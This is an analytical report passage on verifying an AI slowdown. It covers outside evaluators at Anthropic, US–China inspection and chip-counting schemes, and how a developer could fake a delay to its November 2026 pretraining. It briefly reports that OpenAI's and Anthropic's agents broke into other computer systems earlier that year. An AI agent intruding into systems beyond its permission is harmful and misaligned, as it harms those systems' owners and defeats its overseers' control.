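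The evaluator must also be skilled enough to find something a company is trying to hide. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems found several new vulnerabilities, which is a good sign. But two and a half people can follow only a small part of the work in a company that runs more than a billion agent actions a month. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would especially help a competitor, which could have a different evaluator rerun them.

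### Legal backing and the view from Beijing

A law could make it harder for a company to withdraw evaluators' access, but the White House accord of September 2026 creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. President Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Still, a company that broke its promise of independent audits would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no penalty under the accord.

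Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require embedded evaluators and limit the pace of development. To help a rival judge a slowdown, such a law would need to give evaluators access to all of a company's compute, including what it rents, and punish anyone who deceived them. It would also need to let evaluators publish a conclusion about the company's pace even when the supporting evidence stayed secret. Congress can already compel evidence by subpoena, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic, which might bring out evidence that METR could not publish.

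Legal powers of this kind would reassure an American competitor, which would be subject to the same law and could complain to the same regulator. They might do little to reassure Beijing. Chinese officials would probably suspect that an American evaluator would keep quiet about a secret project if the US government asked it to. They could point to the false reports about biological weapons that the FBI and the US Army fed to Moscow after 1969. METR has also worked with government bodies in the United States, Britain and the European Union, which makes it more credible in Washington but may make it less so in Beijing.

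Chinese readers may also have an inflated idea of what the evaluators can see. 钛媒体's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*, relaying a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, described deep access to OpenAI's internal models, source code and training data, but left out the company's right to redact. If Chinese officials believed this and later learned of the restrictions, they might discount the evaluators' next report more than it deserved. They would more easily believe an evaluator from a country that both sides trust, or a team with Chinese members. But an American company would find it much harder to let such evaluators in, because it would least want its code seen by the people Beijing trusts most.

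## Proving restraint to a rival government

An evaluator whom both countries trusted could tell Chinese officials whether one American company had slowed down, but they would also want to know what the US government was doing. If a commercial laboratory appears to slow down, a hostile state may suspect that its researchers and chips have moved to a military project. Leicht and Singer (2026) point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that American AI companies have become central to US national security work despite their public disputes with the Trump administration. No company can prove that its government has no secret project, and its executives may not know whether one exists.

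A company may also need permission to show its evidence to a foreign government, because US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. Most proof of restraint meant for the Chinese government would therefore have to come from the US government.

A state can check some of a rival's claims without the rival's cooperation. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that arms-control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 allowed each side to use its own monitoring systems, called national technical means, and barred the other from interfering with them. Scher expects AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programs, because only data centers and chips leave much of a physical trace and research needs relatively few chips. Intelligence agencies could still look for chip rentals in financial records.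 A government that publicly claims restraint should expect its rival to check the claim against secret evidence.

### What a government could open without a treaty

Governments have sometimes matched a rival's restraint without inspections. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. But both governments already had reasons to withdraw these weapons, and American officials later doubted that Russia had completed its cuts.

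A state that slowed its AI development and wanted a distrustful rival to believe it would probably have to open at least four things:

1. A list of its large data centers, including military ones, with the number of chips in each and a statement of what has stopped and since when.
2. Chipmakers' sales records, so that the rival can check the list.
3. Some of the sites, with the rival choosing which ones and when.
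4. Conversations with people who would know about a secret project, and a promise not to punish them for talking.

Each of these is hard to disclose to a rival. A rival could use a list of military data centers to choose targets. China would also be reluctant because an accurate list might reveal chips smuggled past US export controls. An American engineer who told Chinese officials about a secret project could go to prison, so informants would need to report to a body that both governments accept. Scher suggests rewarding informants, as the US securities regulator does with 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and offering asylum to their families.

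A rival can also infer less from a refusal when cooperation is voluntary. Under nuclear treaties, other states can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of cheating, but without a treaty, states normally refuse. A government could partly solve this by publishing a standing offer of, say, ten short-notice visits a year, because turning down a visit would then break a public promise.

### Six layers of verification

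Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the most detailed account of what the checking would involve. They break it down into four claims that a state must prove:

- Its models and their outputs came from the work it declared.
- Those models, and the data and code behind them, obey the rule.
- It has accounted for all the computing in its known data centers.
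- It has no hidden data centers, or scattered collections of chips, large enough to matter.

A cheater would violate whichever claim the rival checks least well. Suppose inspectors would catch a violation of any of the first three claims 90% of the time but would find a hidden data center only 20% of the time. The rival can then count on only a 20% chance of catching a determined cheater. Raising the 90% to 99% would not improve that chance, but adding a second, independent way of finding hidden sites that worked 30% of the time would raise it to 44%.

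Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four claims.

| Layer | What it supplies | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records that the chips keep of their own work | Needs research; simpler versions exist | Each side may distrust the other's chip suppliers |
| Network taps | Copies of data passing between chips | Needs research | Both sides must vet the devices, and the best versions need redesigned hardware |
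| Physical sensors | Measurements such as power use, compared with declared jobs | Needs research | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programs | Private reports from staff | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Could start soon | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals, computer access | In use | Hard for anyone else to check |

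One proposed verification system has three layers based on people and three based on hardware. According to the study that proposed it, which included interviews with 18 experts, the layers based on people could give some assurance with little preparation. States could probably get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. The system is designed for work that uses thousands of chips for months, so smaller projects may escape it.

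The system checks whether a state has followed a specific technical rule, and a state that slows down alone has to write that rule itself. A promise to start no training run above 10^26 operations before July would be specific enough, whereas "We have slowed down" is too vague for any of the six layers to check.

### Inspectors throughout the laboratories

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that the United States and China could start verifying a slowdown with human inspectors. Under its proposal, called Whole-Lab Inspection, each country's inspectors would work inside the other's AI companies and data centers. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. They could also question employees and use AI systems to search the records for possible violations.

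Inspectors would first check whether the jobs that use the most compute were capability research. They could also check how long AI agents work without supervision, how much compute the company uses to run its own models internally, and which skills its reinforcement learning tasks are meant to improve. These checks would cover most of the ways to slow down that a limit on training runs would miss, including waiting before using new models for research.

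The proposal needs no new technology, because AI companies already log their experiments and many record what their staff do on screen. But nobody has tried it between rival states. It would also require each government to let the other's inspectors read its companies' most valuable research. AI Frontiers argues that these secrets are already poorly protected, since employees change jobs and a state can bribe insiders or break into networks.

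That reply is only partly convincing. Anthropic redacted most of METR's strongest evidence to keep it from competitors, so it evidently believes it still has secrets worth protecting. If Chinese intelligence could already read everything inside American laboratories, it would also know whether those laboratories had slowed down and would hardly need inspectors. The leader would also lose more than the follower from mutual inspection, so the United States would probably lose more than China.

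### Checking limits on research

Scher considers a different kind of rule, a ban on research that makes frontier models more capable, and lists 28 ways to check compliance. They fall into four groups: finding covert projects, monitoring declared organizations, checking what declared chips are doing, and keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading.

For declared organizations, Scher would rely mainly on software that screens code and experiments and passes only suspicious cases to people. Inspectors would also review the code for large training runs and look for undeclared methods. If a run used an unfamiliar technique, someone must have developed it, possibly in secret. This review can therefore reveal research the inspectors never saw, provided the results of that research are used on chips they monitor.

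Some of the 28 verification methods have long precedents. For example, the US nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Another method is easy to start but weak. At least five employees from different divisions would sign a statement every few months that no banned research was under way, but this would not stop a highly competent state from cheating. Whistleblowing, interviews and ordinary intelligence work could also begin soon, while checking what chips are doing needs much more research.

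The main weakness is that research can require very few chips. Barnett's study found that about half of the improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 equivalents to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a covert project would eventually need more chips to test its ideas at scale, which would make it easier to detect.

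### Whether inspectors are enough

AI Frontiers sets out the opposing case, that states will refuse inspection until technology can protect their secrets, and that this technology won't be reliable for years. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues for such technology but doesn't claim that states must have it before they accept inspection. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that records network traffic on one rack of Nvidia chips and repeats some of the calculations to see whether the results match. The startup Lucid Computing has installed similar equipment in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes the results, including failures.

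A rival can get a precise answer by repeating a small sample of the recorded calculations. If 300 randomly chosen jobs all matched their descriptions, the rival could be 95% confident that less than 1% of the recorded work was misdescribed. An inspector reading logs could not easily be that precise. But the check covers only the work that the equipment recorded, and a full-scale version would have to handle millions of chips instead of one rack.

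Which approach is better depends partly on the claim. Inspectors, like outside evaluators, could fairly easily confirm that a company had not started a large training run. To confirm that it had cut the compute it uses for capabilities work, they would have to classify a huge number of jobs, and they would need AI to read the records. Chinese inspectors would be unlikely to trust an American company's model to report on that company, and the company would be unlikely to let a Chinese model read its code. Verifying a detailed claim would therefore still require tools that both sides trust.

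Inspectors could first confirm a simple, temporary limit while engineers test the instruments needed to verify a longer one. Waiting for perfect instruments would rule out checks that are already good enough for simple claims. Still, the word "robustly" in AI Frontiers is too strong for what inspectors can be expected to do, since no rival government has yet admitted them.

### An idle site and a site that does not exist

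A state can show that a declared data center is idle by switching off its power, letting the rival seal the equipment, and leaving a meter that the rival can read. The claim covers only one known site, and the evidence for it gets stronger each day the meter records no power use.

A state's claim that it has no undeclared sites covers every building in the country and any building abroad where it might rent chips. Finding one undeclared site would disprove the claim, but an honest state has nothing it can show inspectors to prove it, however many visits it allows.

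Random visits would help very little. Suppose one of 1,000 possible buildings contains a hidden data center. Fifty random visits would have a 5% chance of finding it. If intelligence narrowed the list to 100 buildings, the same number of visits would have a 50% chance. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets its members demand short-notice inspections anywhere in another member state, but none ever has. A government may hesitate to demand a visit that could expose its sources or find nothing.

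The main alternative is to count chips. AI Frontiers would have the two governments compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the declared total:

possible hidden chips = chips acquired − chips declared − chips scrapped or resold

Small errors in large totals leave a remainder that nobody can explain, as with Iraq's munitions. The table assumes that the records are accurate to within 2% and that each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second.

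| Chips in the country | Chips within the margin of error | Time those chips would need for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20,000 | about 145 days |
| 10 million | 200,000 | about 14 days |

The United States has more chips than China, so if their records are equally accurate, it has a harder time proving that it has no hidden project. An American offer to open every declared data center might therefore reassure Chinese officials less than Americans would expect.

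Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem and expects it to get worse as AI takes over research. A covert project now needs experts as well as chips, and experts can talk, leave or draw attention by disappearing from public view. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. If AI could do all the research, a secret project would need only chips and a few people, so whistleblowers and interviews would become less useful when states needed them most.

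### How Beijing read the American calls

Amodei's September essay asked American companies to slow down and also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. Chinese officials responded mainly to the second request. *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (Xinhua, 2026) reports foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) links the reaction to the essay's demands on chips, smuggling and remote access to foreign data centers.

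In the remarks that Xinhua quoted, Guo objected to the purpose of the slowdown, and inspections cannot answer that objection. Guo did not accuse American companies of planning to fake a slowdown. Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as their lead allowed, and wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. A Chinese official could believe Amodei and conclude that the United States meant to pause while staying ahead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that Washington threaten to restrict trade to bring China to an agreement, but this would be unlikely to make American motives look better in Beijing.

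Chinese officials have shown some concern about the risks, however. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, report that the state-run Global Times dismissed Amodei's essay, but that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. Leicht and Singer expect Beijing's position to soften if Chinese companies see dangerous behavior in their own models.

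American public opinion might also make a slowdown more believable. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Even if Chinese officials doubt that Americans would slow down for the world's benefit, they might believe that politicians would do it to win votes.

### What Washington could know about Chinese restraint

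President Trump rejected the September calls for a slowdown because the United States was ahead and "whoever wins AI, wins". He did not say whether the United States could tell if China slowed down too, and no American official appears to have addressed that question publicly. Leicht and Singer call the science of verification nascent, and Amodei treats checking Chinese compliance as a serious obstacle. John Strand, who owns a computer security company, told TechRadar for an article also called *Pacing the Frontier* that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do the same.

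In one respect, Americans can observe more of Chinese AI development than the Chinese can observe of American development. Several leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models, and some also publish base models that have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. An American laboratory can measure the pretraining loss of those base models on text it has kept secret. Chinese laboratories cannot do this with OpenAI's or Anthropic's base models. But the method works only for models a developer chooses to publish, and a military project would publish nothing.

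US export controls also make Chinese restraint harder to recognize. If Chinese models stopped improving, American analysts would probably credit the controls, since Washington intended them to cause a chip shortage. Looser controls would make a Chinese slowdown easier to interpret but would help China catch up if it did not slow down. In November, Amodei still wanted to pursue coordination with China and keep the controls.

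### What the two governments put in writing

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) records an agreement to set up a China-US AI Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The item does not mention slowing down, limits on training or inspection.

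The two governments used different names for the dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), but Xinhua still used "AI" in its list. The difference is minor, but a pledge to limit frontier training would depend on much finer wording.

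The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, just after the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is one official's spoken account, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

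The incident channel is the most useful of these agreements for a state that wants to show restraint. If an American company stopped training after an accident, Washington could tell Beijing what had happened before Chinese analysts had to guess. Beijing would have only Washington's word for it, but it could ask questions and compare the answers with its own intelligence. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union created a standing commission where each could raise doubts about the other's compliance with their arms treaties. The AI channel could eventually serve the same purpose, but the two governments would first have to agree on a limit to comply with.

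## Anthropic's delayed training run of November 2026

Amodei wrote in a second essay on pacing, published on 30 November 2026, that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. No treaty, law or agreement with a competitor required the delay, and Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted it. OpenAI and Anthropic had paused training earlier in the year after their own agents broke into other computer systems, so outsiders could at least see why those companies might want to stop. For the November delay, outsiders have only Anthropic's word that it happened and why.

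### What Anthropic committed to

Press reports disagreed about what Anthropic was holding back. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, led with a pause in releases. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, wrote that Anthropic was holding off releasing its next model. That is misleading because Anthropic had not begun pretraining the delayed model, which was therefore months from release.

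Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better classifiers to catch misuse, which delayed some launches, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It is unclear whether that pause was still in force on 30 November. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the pause had probably either ended by then or not yet begun.

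| Measure | Status on 30 November | What would end or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model moves from November to January | Under way | Anthropic's own satisfaction with its safety and security progress |
| 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps improve later ones | Adopted as an experiment | Anthropic's decision; it may lengthen the wait |
| No general release of new frontier models | In force or recently ended | Better misuse classifiers |
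| Limited internal use of one frontier model | In force | More testing |
| More than 100 technical staff move to safety and security work | Under way | Anthropic's decision |
| 60-to-90-day wait, compulsory testing, government power to block training or release | Proposed for federal law | A vote in Congress |

Anthropic can reverse every measure in the table that it has already taken. Amodei called the measures first steps that the company hopes to formalize over time, and he still regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

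The announcement also doesn't give the exact length of the delay. Amodei gave a minimum of six weeks but no dates within November or January, so the delay could be as long as 13 weeks, from 1 November to 31 January.

This was probably the delay that Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus, since Amodei gave a similar length and main purpose. If so, Anthropic made the decision before the midterm elections and before its shares began trading. If the delays were separate, Anthropic has slowed its pretraining by more than the essay suggests.

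### How much the measures slow Anthropic

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. But Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to a footnote that Rojas quotes.

Lifland (2026) gives a much less favorable outside estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, Lifland found that the pretraining delay would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The two views are compatible because the first concerns the next model, while Lifland's concerns a level of capability that may take several more models to reach. By then, work that continues during the delay can make up most of the lost time.

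The 14-day wait drew more ridicule but may be more important. Lifland compared it with the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei recommended for legislation.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians have wide uncertainty ranges and assume that a company keeps the wait in place throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, whereas Amodei's proposed legislation covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities".

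Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plans to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks 85 km/h would have been a better figure than 50. For the sake of argument, Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, but Anthropic would lose that much only if its research stopped completely each time. In practice, its researchers would keep working with the previous model, which helps explain why Lifland's estimates are so much lower.

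The effect of the wait also depends on how often Anthropic improves its models. Recently, the company has achieved a new best score every 55 days on average. At that rate, a 14-day wait would keep researchers from using the newest model about a quarter of the time. With a 60-day wait, a better model would usually arrive before researchers could use the previous one, so they would almost always be working with an older model.

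### What the delay cost, and what it would cost a pretender

Anthropic has not published an estimate of the cost of the delay. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would have raised revenue by 10% and arrives six weeks late, Anthropic would lose about $0.8 billion, or about 1% of the $81 billion it had just raised by selling shares. The loss would be much larger if large customers switched permanently to a competitor's better model during the delay.

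The delay also frees chips. If the run would have occupied all of Amazon's New Carlisle site, six weeks there would supply about 820 million chip-hours, worth about $1.6 billion at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Customers already want more compute than Anthropic can supply, so it could probably earn revenue from much of this capacity, and postponing the run might even have been profitable in the short term.

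A developer that was not restrained could therefore have made the same announcement cheaply, in at least three ways:

- It might never have planned to start in November. In that case the "delay" costs nothing.
- It might be short of chips and prefer to serve customers first. The delay then improves its finances, and safety provides a respectable reason.
- It might start pretraining on schedule and hide the run. It would give up the extra revenue from customers but keep all its progress, at the risk that somebody exposes the lie.

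Archimedes, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), raised the first possibility by asking whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time on later stages of training anyway. The charts that Kaplan published four days later fit this explanation, since they included a strong unreleased model dated November. They also fit Amodei's account, because a company with a new model to work on can wait more easily. The same model makes a general failure of Anthropic's research unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a problem specific to the next pretraining run.

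The prospectus is some evidence that the delay was real, because a company that had always intended to start in January would have had to mislead investors about its plans. A shortage of chips could still have caused the delay.

Moving staff is better evidence of a slowdown than announcing a delay, because a company racing to finish a secret model would badly need its senior pretraining researchers, while a company holding back would have less work for them. Anthropic is transferring more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), after moving dozens from the same teams in recent months. Constantin reports that the new group includes several of the company's most senior capabilities leads, whereas the staff Anthropic moved in April were mainly product engineers.

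Some of the work Anthropic did during the delay would also be valuable to a company that was racing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the extra time to help find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Any developer wants to stop competitors and spies from stealing its models, so these repairs are weak evidence that a developer has chosen to slow down.

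The 14-day wait is even easier to imitate. If Anthropic would have tested a new model for two weeks anyway before letting its researchers use it, the wait changes nothing. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier, when their training has ended and what counts as research to improve capabilities. For example, Claude writes most of the company's code, and it is unclear whether ordinary programming by a new model would break the rule.

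### How competitors, investors and critics responded

The same day, OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also described continuing to build smarter AI as "imperative". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they wanted AI companies to agree on those limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. They proposed that everyone slow down under certain conditions, but OpenAI did not offer to match Anthropic's delay.

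RogerDearnaley, another LessWrong commenter, thought OpenAI had already lost about as much time to its safety problems that autumn. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, mentions that OpenAI delayed training in September, but that was too early to be a response to Anthropic.

Google DeepMind gave the opposite impression the day before Amodei's essay when, Constantin reports, it credited self-improvement for a leap in the capability of its Gemini models. No competitor appears to have announced a slowdown in return by 5 December. Five days is little time for a company to change its plans, and one that did might not announce it, just as Anthropic kept quiet about its April freeze for months. Officials in Washington and Beijing also don't appear to have responded publicly to the delay itself.

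ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45. They had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, so part of the rise may have been a recovery unrelated to the essay. Still, a rival could reasonably conclude that shareholders did not expect the delay to do much damage. If shareholders did reward Anthropic for the delay, they would also have rewarded a company that only pretended to delay.

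The rise does create a new risk for a company that lies. Investors who bought shares because they believed in the delay would lose money if the price fell when they learned it was false, a kind of loss that secret training does not usually cause. They would have to show that Anthropic knew the statement was false, which should not be difficult if it had been training the model all along.

Critics offered political and commercial explanations. Heather A. Cam, also commenting on LessWrong, noticed that the six weeks would end close to the start of the new Congress and worried that the delay was a trick. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions on AI were growing as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. This could explain why Amodei published a plan for legislation then, but it does not explain the delay if the October prospectus had already described it.

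Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a slowdown that everyone joins, since it would help a leading company stay ahead. Writing about Amodei's September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and thought such companies should not regulate themselves. Amodei now also asks for a law, but one that held back every company equally could still protect Anthropic's position.

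RogerDearnaley took the announcement more seriously because Anthropic was also moving researchers and improving its security. In the same comment, RogerDearnaley suggested that Anthropic could slow down because Chinese companies were falling behind now that they found it harder to train on American models' outputs. If so, the delay was a real choice, but Anthropic gave up less than Amodei implied and might reverse the decision if Chinese companies began to catch up.

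Amodei calls his theory of how rivals might come to follow Anthropic a "Race to the Top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. A competitor might therefore slow down to attract researchers, without confirming that Anthropic had slowed down.

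That makes verification less important, but it also rewards companies for appearing to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, giving other companies a false idea of how much it matters. Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic, by racing toward superintelligence, encourages others to do the same. In Mowshowitz's view, the company has sometimes done the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes has not, so its record does not settle whether to believe it this time.

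Lifland wants a much larger signal than one company's six-week delay. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Chinese officials would certainly find such a pause easier to notice than the delay, but they would still want to know whether secret research was continuing.

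### What outsiders can check, and when

Neither Anthropic's accounts nor satellite images will show whether it delayed the run, because the company would pay for the chips and run them either way.

Employees could reveal information sooner. Jacob Young, a LessWrong commenter, expected somebody to blow the whistle if Anthropic was using the announcement as cover for racing ahead. That is plausible, but even a run that hundreds of people knew about could easily stay secret for six weeks. California's whistleblower law might protect an employee who reported a secret run to the state, because Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure. Competitors could also find out through their recruiters whether Anthropic's senior pretraining researchers had really moved to other work, but a company might also reassign them because it had just finished a training run.

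The release date of Anthropic's next generation of models will provide a rough check on when the run started. If the run starts on 1 January, takes the 53 days that Nesov's estimate implies for New Carlisle, and is followed by three months of further training and testing, the model would come out in late May. If the run had started in mid-November, the same schedule would allow a release in early April. A release before April would cast doubt on the delay, though Anthropic might have trained the model faster. A later release would be only weak evidence of the delay, because Anthropic could have held back a finished model.

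The model's score will probably not help rivals verify the delay, since even a full six-week setback is hard to distinguish from the usual variation between models. If Lifland's estimate is more accurate, the lasting effect would be only about a tenth of a point on Epoch's index.

METR's staff at Anthropic could confirm much more. They could probably examine both the delay and the 14-day wait without a new agreement, though Anthropic does not appear to have asked METR or any other evaluator to confirm either. To check the delay, METR would need job records from all of Anthropic's chips, including rented ones, and planning documents written before the decision. The records would show whether a large run had begun, and the documents would show whether Anthropic had intended to start in November.

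To verify the wait, METR would have to examine how Anthropic used a new model in the 14 days after training ended and judge which tasks counted as capability research. Outsiders usually do not know when training ends, so they could not tell when the wait had begun.

| Later evidence | Likely date | What would raise confidence | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's statement | January 2027 or later | Plans show a November start and logs show no large run before January | Anthropic refuses access to the logs or plans |
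| Start of pretraining | January or later | Anthropic first meets a stated safety goal that outsiders can check | The run starts as soon as new chips arrive, with no account of what improved |
| Staff moves | Early 2027 | Senior researchers are still doing safety work months later | Most return to their old teams when pretraining starts |
| Accounts of former employees | Any time | Several people independently describe the delay | One credible account of a hidden run |
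| Release of the next generation | Spring or summer 2027 | Release in late May or after, with published training dates | Release before April |

Anthropic's decision in January on whether to extend the delay may be more informative than the original announcement. Extending it while Anthropic had enough chips and its competitors were releasing better models would be a much greater sacrifice than the first six weeks, and a company that had only relabelled a gap in its schedule would have little reason to make it. Starting on time would not prove that the delay was fake, since Anthropic might have finished the security work. But Amodei has not said publicly what that work must achieve, so outsiders will have trouble telling whether Anthropic met its own standard or just stopped waiting.
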